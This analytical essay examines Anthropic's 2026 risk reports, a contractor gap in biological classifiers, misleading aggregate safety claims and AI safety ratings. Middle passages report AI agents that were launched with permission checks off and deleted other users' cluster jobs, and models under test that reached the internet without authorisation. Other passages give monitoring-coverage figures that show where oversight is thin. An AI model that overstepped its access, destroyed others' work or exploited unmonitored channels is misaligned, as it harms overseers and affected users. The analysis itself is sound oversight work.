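In April 2026, an outside tip revealed another failure on the same platforms. A few contractors at data-labelling vendors had used a flaw in a platform to obtain a key to Anthropic's models, and had then used models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models at the time, without biological classifiers to block misuse. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning of it and closed the route the same day. The contractors did not reach model weights, customer data or the company's core networks.

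The incident involved only a few people, but it exposed a weakness separate from the classifier gap, which concerned what contractors could ask the models they were supposed to use. This time, contractors also got access to other models, so Anthropic could not have relied on work assignments to keep its most capable systems away from people it had not vetted.

In the August report, Anthropic also raised its rating to "low" for a different kind of catastrophe, in which a model itself acts against its developer's wishes in a high-stakes setting. The change followed a series of incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic wrote that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'" and that it had raised the rating to reflect uncertainty. Readers who saw only the two new ratings could not tell that Anthropic had raised this one as a precaution about current risk and the other to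 correct a past assessment.

Most press coverage focused on the first of these changes. Axios' headline, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), combined it with news of an internal model that Anthropic does not plan to release. The Next Web considered the classifier gap more serious than either.

### A known gap and an uncounted surface

A company can leave a known gap out of its report, or it can assess its risks without counting one of its platforms. Both errors make the overall rating look better than it should. More candour helps prevent the first, but preventing the second requires a complete list of the places where the company's models run.

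The February report does well on candour. Anthropic disclosed, with no obvious need to, that it would offer a model without classifiers to potentially millions of government users and that it was fixing jailbreaks more slowly than it wanted. Nothing in either account of the August report suggests that the February report concealed a known contractor gap.

Anthropic did know the platforms existed. It hired the vendors and used the workers' judgments, and someone there had set up the flag. But by its own account, it had not treated the platforms as a place where risk could arise. The people assessing the risk may have thought of human feedback as part of building a model, and so looked for danger only where customers used the finished product.

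The structure of the February report made this mistake easy. Its table sorted models by level of protection, as if each model had the same protection everywhere. Opus 4.6 appeared as an ASL-3 model, although it lacked the most important ASL-3 safeguard on one set of platforms. When Anthropic announced the new version of its policy, it had likewise written that it activated ASL-3 safeguards "for relevant models" in May 2025. That was true on Anthropic's main services, but it gave no information about the other platforms where those models ran.

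Anthropic had two procedures that might have caught the problem. It said it periodically inventoried its models across different surfaces to check that its safeguards still applied. It also sent identical test prompts to its models on Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and its own service, and checked that the classifiers blocked the same content on each. This is a sensible way to find a classifier that has failed on one of the three, but it cannot reveal a surface that nobody has put on the list. Even if the contractors' traffic passed through Anthropic's own service, a test prompt without the internal-use flag would have been blocked as normal, so it would not have revealed the problem.

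Anthropic's final judgment on this risk had a similar limit. It said it had made a strong enough case that neither its "product surfaces" nor theft of its weights would make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Contractor platforms fit neither category. They are not products that anyone buys, and Anthropic was paying the contractors to use the models, so they had no need to steal the weights.

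The August report describes other activity that Anthropic's monitoring missed. In one case, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic was not logging this employee's use of AI, and its automated monitoring did not cover it either. Because of old instructions, the agent started helper agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs on the cluster. According to ai.rud.is, staff learned about the agents from the damage. Anthropic believes the helper meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

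Anthropic also missed a problem in its cybersecurity tests. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, counts 141,006 occasions on which models under test had internet access that Anthropic had not intended. Anthropic discovered this only after OpenAI's troubles prompted it to search its past records. Together with the contractor platforms, these cases support Anthropic's warning that it may have more gaps of this kind.

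The August report does give more detail about Anthropic's monitoring, including the share of internal traffic that automated monitors examine in each category. They examine all of the extended-thinking output from common agent tools, a quarter of the high-impact actions by common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal traffic in which models use tools, and 0.02% of the rest. ai.rud.is notes that the cyber incidents behind the higher rating all happened in the 0.2% category. Figures like these show readers where there is little monitoring, but only for the categories the company has thought to list.

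Anthropic has since begun to address a related weakness. At the end of August, it said it had extended monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents and was building safeguards to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. The cyber incidents prompted this work, but the same approach could help with internal-use flags, because protection would no longer rely only on each employee choosing the right settings.

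### Who could have caught the omission?

An outside reviewer, METR (2026), examined only one section of Anthropic's February report. That section covers automated research and development, including whether AI could speed up research enough to upset the balance of power or escape human control. METR stated this limit and published both its original review and an updated one.

METR had more information about that section than the public did. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists an internal review of the report, some results of Anthropic's monitoring for faster AI research, and details of a staff survey. METR had also seen a version of the report with five passages that the public version leaves out. None of this was evidence about biological classifiers or contractors. METR could not vouch for the rating on chemical and biological weapons and did not claim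 to, so it would have been a mistake to cite its review as support for the whole report.

A broader review might also have missed the platforms if it had relied on Anthropic's list of surfaces, which omitted them. To find them, reviewers would have had to check the list against an independent source, such as vendor contracts or records of all traffic reaching the models.

Since 29 April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, has been able to request an external review of risk reports and approve the reviewers. It did not use this power for the August report. thezvi thinks it should do so next time at the latest.

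Anthropic had one of its own models, Claude Mythos 5, review the August draft. It gave the model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or redacted too much of what the company knew. The 24-minute review first acknowledged the conflict of interest in having a Claude model judge an assessment of Claude models, then called the work candid and largely faithful.

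The review also contained three criticisms, which Anthropic published. The first was that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". The second was that a mechanism for keeping certain material out of training data had failed repeatedly, and some test material had leaked into that data. The third was that Anthropic had entirely redacted an incident that, in the model's assessment, was among the most informative about whether its models behave as intended, when it could have published a more abstract version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that, with more time, the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail.

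Publishing these criticisms gave readers information they would not otherwise have had. The review also disclosed that senior people at Anthropic had disagreed about whether to raise the misalignment rating. But the model's task was to check for concealment by comparing the draft with what the company knew. A model with access to Anthropic's code could in principle also search for surfaces missing from the report, but that is a different and much longer task. For both tasks, outsiders would have to trust a reviewer that Anthropic had built and whose access it controlled.

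### How much credit does the correction deserve?

The correction is good evidence that Anthropic will publish embarrassing facts. Anthropic described the gap, gave the number of people and exchanges involved, and changed a rating it could have left alone. thezvi, who had been sceptical of the risk reports at first, thought somewhat better of the company afterwards. He had expected mistakes at least as bad, but had not expected Anthropic to tell the public about all of them. His better opinion depends on Anthropic not leaving out the worst.

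This case is weaker evidence that risk reports find such problems. The gap had been open for about nine months when Anthropic prepared the February report, and the assessment missed it. The report therefore gave the whole company a risk rating that did not apply to some of its platforms. Regular reports gave Anthropic an occasion to make the correction, and the published rating gave it something specific to correct, but only after somebody had found the problem.

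The corrected rating appeared on 14 August, about four months after the gap closed in April. Anthropic needed time to search 133 million exchanges, and it had promised a new report only every three to six months. But once it knew that the February assessment had missed these platforms, it could have added a short notice before finishing the investigation. The original omission was an honest mistake, but without a notice, Anthropic knowingly left it uncorrected for readers who still relied on the old rating.

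The case is a stronger argument against a single rating for the whole company. Anthropic had tested its classifiers, paid outsiders to attack them and explained its reasoning at length, but the rating was still wrong because one entry was missing from its inventory. More evidence about how well the classifiers worked would not have helped, because they were not running on the missing platforms. The corrected rating accounts for this gap, but it could be wrong for the same reason if Anthropic has missed any others.

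Disclosure also has drawbacks for the company. Anthropic's openness about the cyber incidents, for example, led to further demands from Congress. On 2 September US congressman Greg Casar (2026) called the company's answers to his questions "insufficient". He complained that it had not released the logs he had requested or said how often its internal models had exceeded their authorised limits in the past year. His questions about incidents that harmed other organisations are reasonable, but he could ask them in such detail partly because Anthropic had disclosed the incidents. A company that had kept similar failures secret would not have received such a letter.

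According to The Next Web, no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Anthropic says it disclosed its failures partly so that other developers would check for the same ones. Other frontier developers also use paid workers to train and test their models, so they could have the same gap. Until they state whether their blocking classifiers run on those workers' platforms, outsiders cannot tell from public information whether Anthropic was more careless than its rivals or just more open about its failures.

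## How can an overall safety claim be true and still mislead?

Anthropic's statement that it had activated its stronger safeguards "for relevant models" was true of its main services, but a reader could have taken it to cover the contractor platforms too.

### The argument and its premises

The case against an aggregate claim of this kind has four premises:

1. The claim is true of the company as a whole, or of its main product.
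2. Readers take it to hold for the particular surface that they use or that could affect them.
3. The speaker knows, or should know, that it does not hold there.
4. The omitted fact would change what readers do.

If all four conditions hold, the claim misleads people about something important and the speaker is responsible. Even if the speaker didn't know that the claim fails for some product, readers who apply it to that product will form a false belief. The speaker's knowledge affects how much they are to blame, while the error is more serious the more it affects readers' decisions.

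Whether an overall safety claim is true depends on how one reads it. If "our models have this safeguard" means every model in every product, a single gap makes it false. If it means that the models generally have the safeguard, it may be true, but it could still mislead readers who assume there are no exceptions. A company accused of making a false statement will prefer the looser reading, but that reading doesn't answer the charge of misleading people.

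Different readers interpret an overall safety claim differently. A hospital that buys access through a contract can check the terms for that product. Someone who sees the claim in a headline has no reason to ask which product it covers. Some of the people at risk, such as those in the photographs that Grok altered, may not use the product.

It is hard to establish what a company knew when it made a claim, because its knowledge is spread among many people. At Anthropic, the people who set the flag and hired the vendors may never have shared what they knew with those who wrote the February risk report. Even allowing for hindsight, a developer that rates the risk from all its activities can reasonably be expected to know where its models run, since nobody outside the company can compile that list.

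An omission counts only if it affects decisions, which excludes trivia such as a classifier that failed for ten minutes. Courts apply a similar test to half-truths. The contractor gap was not trivial by Anthropic's own measure, because the company raised its rating when it took the gap into account. If they had known about the gap, governments and biosecurity specialists might have acted differently, and vendors might have screened their workers more carefully. An office worker who used Claude to summarise documents would probably have kept using it in the same way.

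### From the whole to the part

The fallacy of division is inferring that a part has a property merely because the whole has it. For example, a choir can be loud even if one of its singers is silent.

If every surface a company has counted has a certain safeguard, then a contractor platform has it too, provided the company counted that platform. The inference fails if only most of the counted surfaces have the safeguard. It also fails if the company left the platform out of its count, even if the company says that "all" surfaces have the safeguard. Anthropic's February assessment left out a contractor platform in this way.

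A company that adds up the risk from all its products can accurately report a low total even if one little-used product is dangerous to the people it affects.

In ordinary English, it is often unclear which of these claims a speaker is making. "Our models have safeguards" is what linguists call a generic, a general statement without "all", "most" or "some". *Generic Statements Require Little Evidence for Acceptance but Have Powerful Implications* (Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman, 2010) tested such sentences with invented animals. People who read that "lorches have purple feathers" took it to mean that nearly all lorches have them. Yet people also accepted such sentences as true when only 10% or 30% of the animals had the feature. A company could therefore sincerely say that its models have safeguards when only some do, and readers could take it to mean that nearly all do.

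### How a speaker conveys more than the words

H. P. Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975) gives the standard account of the gap between what a speaker says and what listeners take from it. Listeners assume that a speaker is cooperating. They expect the speaker to give as much information as the conversation requires, to say nothing the speaker believes is false or lacks evidence for, to stay relevant and to be clear. Grice used the term "implicature" for what listeners infer from the words and this assumption together. In his best-known example, a teacher recommends a student for a philosophy job by praising only his English and his attendance. The letter contains no criticism, but any reader will conclude that the student is bad at philosophy.

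Suppose a buyer asks whether a company's AI could help somebody make a biological weapon, and the company replies, "Our models have bioweapon safeguards." The buyer may reason that the company would know of any exceptions and, if it were being cooperative, would have mentioned them because they matter to the question. The buyer then concludes that there are no exceptions, though the company never said so.

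Grice's test for an implicature, something a speaker implies without stating, is whether the speaker can cancel it without self-contradiction. The company could have added "but not on our contractor platforms" without contradicting its reply, so the reply implied that there were no exceptions but did not state it.

This account depends on the reader's trust. Readers who treat a safety claim as advertising will infer less from it, and a company is not to blame for every rash inference. But a company that publishes an assessment of its "activities as a whole" invites readers to assume that it has included everything that matters.

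### Lies, half-truths, vagueness and silence

Different ways of misleading with a true safety claim can leave a reader with the same false belief but need different corrections. The examples below use an imaginary company that has blocking classifiers on its public products but not on its contractor platforms.

| Form | What the company tells readers | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | "Blocking classifiers run on every surface," written by someone who knows otherwise | The writer believes the statement is false |
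| Half-truth | "We protect our models with blocking classifiers" | It is true of the public products, but readers will extend it to the rest |
| Vagueness | "We have robust protections in place" | Hardly any fact could prove it false, so readers supply their own meaning |
| Silence | Nothing about classifiers or contractors | Readers are left with whatever they already assumed |

If the writer of the first sentence believed it, it would be a mistake and not a lie. A half-truth can also be innocent, because the writer may not know the missing fact or may not realize that readers need it.

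An omission becomes misleading when a company discusses the surrounding subject. In February, Anthropic published a detailed list of who could use its models without classifiers, but the list was misleading because it omitted contractors. If Anthropic had published nothing on the subject, readers would have known they lacked that information.

A safety claim can be vague even when the report is full of numbers. The LessWrong post *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* gives OpenAI's hacking tests as an example. OpenAI argued that its models could not "sufficiently succeed" in professional-level challenges, although its Deep Research system solved 70% of them. Without a definition of "sufficiently", a reader can't tell what score would have counted against the claim.

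### Three sample claims

The claim "Our models have bioweapon safeguards" doesn't specify which models, safeguards or surfaces it covers. Refusal training counts as a safeguard, so the claim would have been true even of Anthropic's contractor platforms during the months they had no classifiers. A reader learns almost nothing from it about whether the main safeguard is running on a given surface.

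An overall safety claim can also hide differences that a company introduced on purpose. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's newer pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, again differ only in their safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. A reader assessing biological risk therefore needs to know which of the two a claim is about.

"Our most capable model is protected" is more specific, and readers could draw opposite conclusions from it. One reader may conclude that the company has dealt with its most dangerous model, so the others must be protected or harmless. Another, who follows Grice more closely, may wonder why the company didn't say "all our models" and suspect that it couldn't. The sentence doesn't establish which reader is right, or even that the most capable model is protected on every surface.

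In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic concluded that the new model did not advance capabilities beyond those of its most capable model. Such comparisons can be informative, because if the stronger model can't do something, a model that is weaker in every relevant respect probably can't either. But safeguards on the stronger model don't imply that the weaker one has them too, because classifiers are separate from the model. A weaker model may also still be dangerous. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* points out that Anthropic's repeated observation that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4 did not show that Sonnet 4 lacked dangerous capabilities.

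The phrase "most capable" also refers to different models at different times, some of which may not be on sale. thezvi describes Mythos 5.2 as a variant of what Anthropic calls Model 3, while the company also has an internal Model 4. METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and that estimate concerned Model 4. Customers who read about "our most capable model" could easily assume it is the one they can buy.

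"We rate the risk as low" is a judgment about total risk. If the assessors counted the products that lack durable safeguards, they judged that those products don't add enough risk to push the total above "low". Those products could still be unsafe for some of the people they affect. If the assessors left them out, readers can't infer anything about them from the rating. The wording is the same in both cases, so readers have to find out what the assessors counted.

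A rating of "low" is also hard to refute. thezvi complains that Anthropic's judgments about whether a new model crosses a risk threshold are ultimately "a function of vibes", and asks what higher test result would have triggered the next biological threshold. He still agrees with most of the decisions, including the one on biology. A vague rating can be correct, but readers cannot easily check it or notice when it stops being correct.

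### What "safer than its predecessor" means

Developers often compare a new model with the previous one. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) explains that when the company makes this comparison, it means that the new model "scored better on a set of evals someone built". Evals, or evaluations, are tests. A safety evaluation measures how likely a model is to cause or contribute to harm in response to a given input, and how severe that harm would be, rather than what the model is able to do.

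The comparison's value for a particular surface depends on what Anthropic tested. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that some evaluations run with the standard safeguards disabled to measure the model's baseline behaviour. A better score in those conditions is relevant to a contractor platform without classifiers, but it doesn't show whether classifiers are running elsewhere. A better score with classifiers on may not apply to the contractor platform at all. Anthropic recommends that developers document their test configurations so that others can reproduce the results. Readers need the same information to see which surfaces the test setup resembles.

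A safety score can also improve without the model becoming safer in the way readers assume. Anthropic gives the example of a model that refuses every question about suicide, which would do well on a test that counts refusals but would fail a person in crisis. Tests with a single question miss failures that emerge over a conversation. People extract harmful information by escalating gradually, and a model that handles the first message well may go wrong by the fifth. The order of the answer options can also change a result, so Anthropic wants developers to report statistical uncertainty to help readers distinguish real progress from noise.

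A claim that a new model is "safer" than the last one may reflect only how often it fails, and not how much damage each failure does. Suppose the new model gives harmful help in 1% of test conversations, down from 2%, but is capable enough that each failure does three times as much damage. The expected harm per conversation rises by half, even though the model scores better on the test.

In *What Did We Actually Measure?* (2026), Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology recommends reading evaluations as scientists read papers, by asking what the researchers actually measured and what claims that supports. One of her examples is a study that claims a treatment suppresses the production of a protein because treated cells contain less of it. The cells might be making as much as before and breaking it down faster. Similarly, when a developer calls a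 model "safer than its predecessor" because it scored better, the scores support that claim only for the version, inputs and conditions tested.

A developer can make a comparison with an earlier model more useful by stating where it doesn't hold. In the system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic stated the exceptions right after comparing the model with its predecessor.

### Do readers treat silence as bad news?

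Half-truths would do little harm if readers were suspicious enough. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed why buyers might be that suspicious of sellers who know the quality of their product and can prove it at no cost.

Imagine five companies whose safeguards each deserve a different grade from 1 to 5, where 5 is the best. If none of them discloses its grade, readers can only assume the average, 3, so the companies with grades 4 and 5 do better by disclosing. Readers then know that the silent companies have grades 1 to 3, with an average of 2, so the company with grade 3 discloses too. The average falls to 1.5, so the company with grade 2 also discloses. Only the company with grade 1 stays silent, and readers can infer its grade. Economists call this process unravelling. If it worked in practice, nobody would need laws to make companies disclose their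 grades.

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested the prediction in laboratory experiments with a very similar game. One player, the sender, saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to reveal it to another player, the receiver. Senders could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was high, and receivers earned more when it was accurate.

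Senders revealed good numbers and withheld bad ones, so unravelling was only partial. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld numbers unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. Senders' beliefs about receivers' reactions were accurate on average, and those who expected generous guesses withheld more.

Film studios seem to benefit from the same leniency. In *To Review or Not to Review?*, Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012) studied films that studios had kept from critics until release. These films tended to be worse than average, but withholding them was associated with box-office takings 10% to 30% higher than expected. This is a market correlation, not an experimental finding, but it is consistent with the laboratory result.

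Readers of AI safety reports are in a harder position than the receivers in the laboratory, who knew that a number existed and that the sender had seen it. Few outsiders knew that contractor platforms could be a source of risk, so they had no reason to notice when a report left them out. Readers also rarely get feedback. Those who relied on Anthropic's February rating waited almost six months for the correction, and other gaps may never become public. Unravelling also requires an informed sender. If a company hasn't noticed a gap, a reader who takes its silence as a sign of concealment will be wrong.

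A column on the economics site VoxEU recommends that policymakers help customers "understand the sound of silence". To do this for AI companies, policymakers would first need a list of the products each company could have reported on.

### Partial labels and misleading truths

Disclosing some gaps can make the others harder to notice. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear, Collins and Rand (2020) showed people news headlines and attached warnings to some of the false ones. In the first study, with 5,271 online participants, the warnings made people somewhat less likely to believe those headlines. But people also rated headlines without warnings, including false ones that nobody had checked, as more accurate than a control group did.

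The second study asked 1,568 participants which headlines they would consider sharing. The control group, which saw no warnings, was willing to share 29.8% of the false headlines. When some false headlines carried warnings, the figure fell to 16.1% for those but rose to 36.2% for the false headlines without one. The researchers also tried marking some true headlines as verified, which meant that people could no longer take a missing label as approval. Willingness to share unlabelled false headlines then fell to 26.9%, slightly below the control group.

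The readers had reason to trust unmarked headlines more. Suppose five of ten headlines are false and checkers mark four of those five. Five of the six unmarked headlines are true, so the chance that an unmarked headline is true has risen from one half to five sixths. Readers go wrong when they believe the checkers examined more headlines than they did. Anthropic's February list of exemptions could have had the same effect, because a reader impressed by the company's candour had good reason to think that a classifier covered everyone not on the list.

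In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser, Gino and colleagues (2017) studied paltering, which is deliberate deception using true statements. For example, a seller asked about a car's engine trouble might reply that the car started perfectly in last week's frost. Across two pilot studies and six experiments, mostly about negotiation, the researchers found that paltering is common and that many negotiators prefer it to lying. More than half of the executives surveyed on a Harvard negotiation course admitted to paltering in at least some of their negotiations. Paltering could win negotiators a better deal, but it also made deadlock more likely and damaged their reputation when the other side found out.

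People who paltered also judged it by the accuracy of their words, while their targets judged it by the false impression it created. Targets were especially critical when the true statement answered a direct question. Company staff who write a carefully worded safety claim may therefore feel honest while their readers feel deceived. But the negotiators misled people on purpose, which Anthropic apparently did not.

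None of these studies tested AI safety reports. Their participants guessed numbers, read headlines or negotiated, and no published experiment appears to have examined what people infer from a developer's system card or risk rating. Specialists may be more sceptical than the participants were, and the public may pay too little attention to infer anything. The studies make it plausible that readers read too much into an overall claim, but they can't show how many do so. Researchers could test this directly and cheaply by giving some readers an overall claim and others a statement for each surface, then asking both groups what they believe about a surface without the safeguard.

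### In defence of the summary

Any summary has to leave out some details and qualifications, and readers who want them can turn to the full document. Few people will read all of Anthropic's August risk report, and a one-word rating may serve the rest better than no information.

Expert readers also check the scope. In its review of Anthropic's February report, METR noted that both the report and the review made claims only about Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so neither applied to Claude Mythos Preview. For the August report, Anthropic provided sections on the dates it covers, on unreleased models and on models outside the main misalignment assessment. A specialist can use these sections to see what a rating covers and warn other readers, as METR did for the February report.

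This defence works for limits that the company has stated. METR's note was about models, which Anthropic had named. Even careful readers couldn't have found the contractor platforms, because the document didn't mention them. The defence also relies on the warning reaching the people who saw the summary, and a footnote in a technical review reaches fewer people than a headline.

A long list of exceptions can make safeguards look weaker than they are. Someone who reads that thousands of people may use a model without classifiers could conclude that the safeguards have many gaps, when most of those people are vetted scientists at one company. A rival that publishes no list will look safer. Minor exceptions can also obscure a major one if a report gives a ten-minute outage as much space as a platform with 50,000 users.

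These are reasons to choose exceptions by importance and to give their size, but they don't justify omitting a large one that the company knows about. A one-sentence summary can include it, as in "Blocking classifiers run on our public products but not on the platforms used by about 50,000 contractors."

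## Can one grade or percentage sum up a company's safety?

Unlike a one-sentence summary, a bare grade or percentage cannot include an exception. Whoever calculates it has to decide how much each product counts, and that choice can affect the result more than any change to the safeguards.

### One company, several percentages

Imagine a company with three deployment surfaces. All the numbers in this example are invented. The company's main app and its API together carry 99% of its traffic, and each blocks 99% of dangerous requests. An older app, which the company has neglected, carries the other 1% of traffic and blocks only 20%. To get an overall rate, the company multiplies each blocking rate by the share of traffic and adds the results:

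(0.99 × 99%) + (0.01 × 20%) = 98.2%

This figure is accurate if dangerous requests follow ordinary traffic, so that only one in a hundred goes to the older app. But people who want dangerous answers have a reason to go where they can get them. If half of the dangerous requests move to the older app, the overall rate falls sharply:

(0.50 × 99%) + (0.50 × 20%) = 59.5%

Of every 1,000 dangerous requests, 405 now get through instead of about 18, although every safeguard works as before. If m is the share of dangerous requests that go to the older app, the company blocks 99% − (79% × m) of all dangerous requests. This rate doesn't depend on the app's share of ordinary traffic, so a company can't calculate it from traffic figures alone.

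A company that relies on the traffic-weighted rate may also fix the wrong thing. Suppose it can make only one improvement. It could cut failures on the two strong surfaces from 1% to 0.1%, which would raise the overall rate from 98.2% to 99.1%. Or it could bring the older app up to the standard of the others, which would raise the rate to 99.0%. The first option looks slightly better. But once half of the dangerous requests go to the older app, the first option gives a rate of about 60% and the second gives 99%.

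### Accidents and deliberate misuse

An average works well for accidental harm that falls evenly on users. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine and gets the wrong dose did not choose that app for its mistakes. To estimate how many people get wrong answers, a company can multiply the number of such questions each product receives by that product's error rate, then add up the results. A small app with a high error rate adds little to the total, and the company may help more people by slightly improving its main app. This reasoning fails if the harm is uneven, for example because the small app is popular with children.

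Deliberate misuse is different because the person can choose the surface and needs to find only one that works. If attempts were independent, a misuser would need about 69 of them on one of the strong surfaces for an even chance of succeeding at least once. On the older app, the first attempt would have an 80% chance of success. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from failure and companies suspend accounts, but the gap is so large that the older app would probably still be much easier to misuse.

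Misuse risk therefore depends on the weakest surface a misuser can reach. An unfiltered model on a sealed government network is harder to reach than one in a public app. But a surface that isn't public can still be reachable, as Anthropic's contractor platforms were.

The lowest score also has faults. A company with one neglected app gets the same score as a company that protects nothing. Adding a surface can lower a company's lowest score but never raise it, so large companies will tend to look worse than small ones that take equal care. If testers try only a few prompts on each surface, the lowest score will also partly reflect bad luck.

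There are at least four ways to combine the surfaces into one figure, and each gives the imaginary company a different result. The table assumes that the older app has 10% of the company's users and would account for half of the harm expected without safeguards.

| Combine surfaces by | Overall figure | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 98.2% | How many dangerous requests does the company block if they follow ordinary traffic? | Misusers can choose where to go |
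| Users | 91.1% | How well do the safeguards work on the surface of a typical user? | It counts a dangerous user the same as a harmless one |
| Hazard | 59.5% | How much of the expected harm do the safeguards prevent? | Somebody has to estimate where misusers will go and how much damage they could do |
| Worst case | 20% | What would someone find who looked for the weakest surface? | It gives no information about the other surfaces |

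Percentages weighted by traffic and by users can differ widely, because one business sending automated requests may generate more traffic than thousands of people typing their own messages. Weighting by hazard comes closest to what a risk assessor wants to know, but it requires the most guesswork. A company could calculate the other three figures using only data it could collect about its own products, if it has listed them all.

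### The AI Safety Index

Outside raters rarely have such data. They usually combine different kinds of evidence about a company, not results from its different products. A prominent example is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The fourth edition, from Summer 2026, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

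The Institute gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades, from F (worth 0) to A (worth 4.0), in the domains where they had expertise. They could weight the indicators within each domain as they saw fit. The Institute averaged the reviewers' grades to get a score for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get the overall score.

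| Company | Overall grade | Score | Highest and lowest domain grades | Flagship model in the risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B+ to D+ | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | B- to D+ | GPT-5.5 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | B- to D | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- to F | Muse Spark |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | C- to F | GLM 5 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | C- to F | Qwen 3.5 Max |
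| xAI | F | 0.65 | D to F | Grok 4.1 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D- to F | V4 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | D- to F | Mistral Large 3 |

Letter grades can exaggerate small differences. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ in the previous edition to C, but its score of 2.28 is only 0.02 below a C+, and the text of the results section still lists it as a C+. The Institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C means that the reviewers agreed or that some gave a B and others a D.

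Because all six domains count equally, a company can make up for a serious failure in one with good results in the others. Anthropic received a B- for current harms, but an F there would have lowered its overall score by at most half a point and its overall grade from C+ to C. The ten indicators on information sharing together also count as much as the four on governance. Readers can partly correct for the equal weighting because the Institute publishes the domain grades beside the overall one.

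None of the 37 indicators, as the Future of Life Institute defines them, compares the safeguards on a company's different products. The risk assessment domain covers each company's "current flagship models", and the evidence on dangerous capabilities concerns one model per company. A few indicators cover particular kinds of access or use, namely whether a company stops customers from removing safeguards through fine-tuning, its monitoring of internal use, and military use. But a company could do well on all of these while one of its apps lacked a filter that the others had.

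A failure in one product can lower a company's grade. Reviewers cited Grok's sexualised images when they gave xAI an F for current harms. But readers cannot tell from the F that xAI had restricted Grok's public account much more tightly than its standalone app.

The Institute would find it hard to do better because it relies on public information. It acknowledges that it "must assume official reports are truthful" and that companies control what they disclose. Its indicator on dangerous capabilities leaves out internal use because companies reveal too little about it. Anthropic disclosed the gap on its contractor platforms only in August, after the Index came out, so the company's C+ doesn't reflect that gap.

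### Mistral's objection

Mistral, a French company that publishes the weights of its models, came last in the Index. The company responded that the Index's framework does not suit its approach to developing models, according to The Straits Times' *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think-tank warns*. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Mistral argued that the method penalises open-source work. It said that businesses using its models decide how to fine-tune and deploy them, and can build in the safeguards their circumstances require. It added that a few companies deciding "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone would also be a risk.

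Max Tegmark, who chairs the Institute, told AFP that he was very disappointed by Mistral's result and that the Institute had "reached out many, many times" without getting a response to its survey. The missing response may explain why the reviewers had so little evidence about Mistral, but it doesn't address the complaint about the method.

The complaint has some merit. If a hospital added strict filters to a Mistral model, Mistral's grade would not reflect them. Some indicators also fit hosted products better than downloadable weights. One is whether a company discloses its system prompts, the standing instructions it gives a deployed model, but a business that runs an open-weight model can write its own.

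Most of Mistral's low grades have other causes, though. The Institute's main recommendations to Mistral are to publish a safety framework, engage seriously with extreme risks and improve its results on safety benchmarks. A company can do all three and still publish its models' weights. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, which also release open models, finished fifth, sixth and eighth, but none of them has published a safety framework either, so it is hard to tell how much of the pattern is due to openness.

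Mistral's argument also raises a problem for any rating of the company, including a favourable one. If its customers are responsible for safeguards, Mistral may not know how many of the products that use its models have them. A rater could test altered copies of the weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, but could not infer from the result how safe a particular customer's product is.

### Scoring the policy instead of the product

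A percentage, like a letter grade, depends on what the rater measured, even though it can look more exact. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published policies of twelve companies for SaferAI, a research organisation specialising in AI risk management. They used 65 criteria drawn partly from practice in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

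Anthropic's score of 34% is a weighted average of marks for what the company's policy contains. It doesn't measure how safe Anthropic's products are or what share of them have safeguards. A criterion gets 0% if the policy doesn't mention it, 50% if the policy deals with it moderately well, and 100% if the policy's treatment of it is exemplary. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". The researchers describe their standard as aspirational and say that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

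Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they assessed only written policies, so their scores may be too low for companies with good but undocumented practices and too high for companies that break their promises. They point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. They also acknowledge that they gave marks for having a commitment without judging whether it was a good one, so a company could earn marks for setting danger thresholds even if they were far too high.

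A policy can also score well for safeguards that one of the company's products lacks. And a score can stay in use after the policy has changed. Anthropic's 34% is for the May 2025 version of its policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

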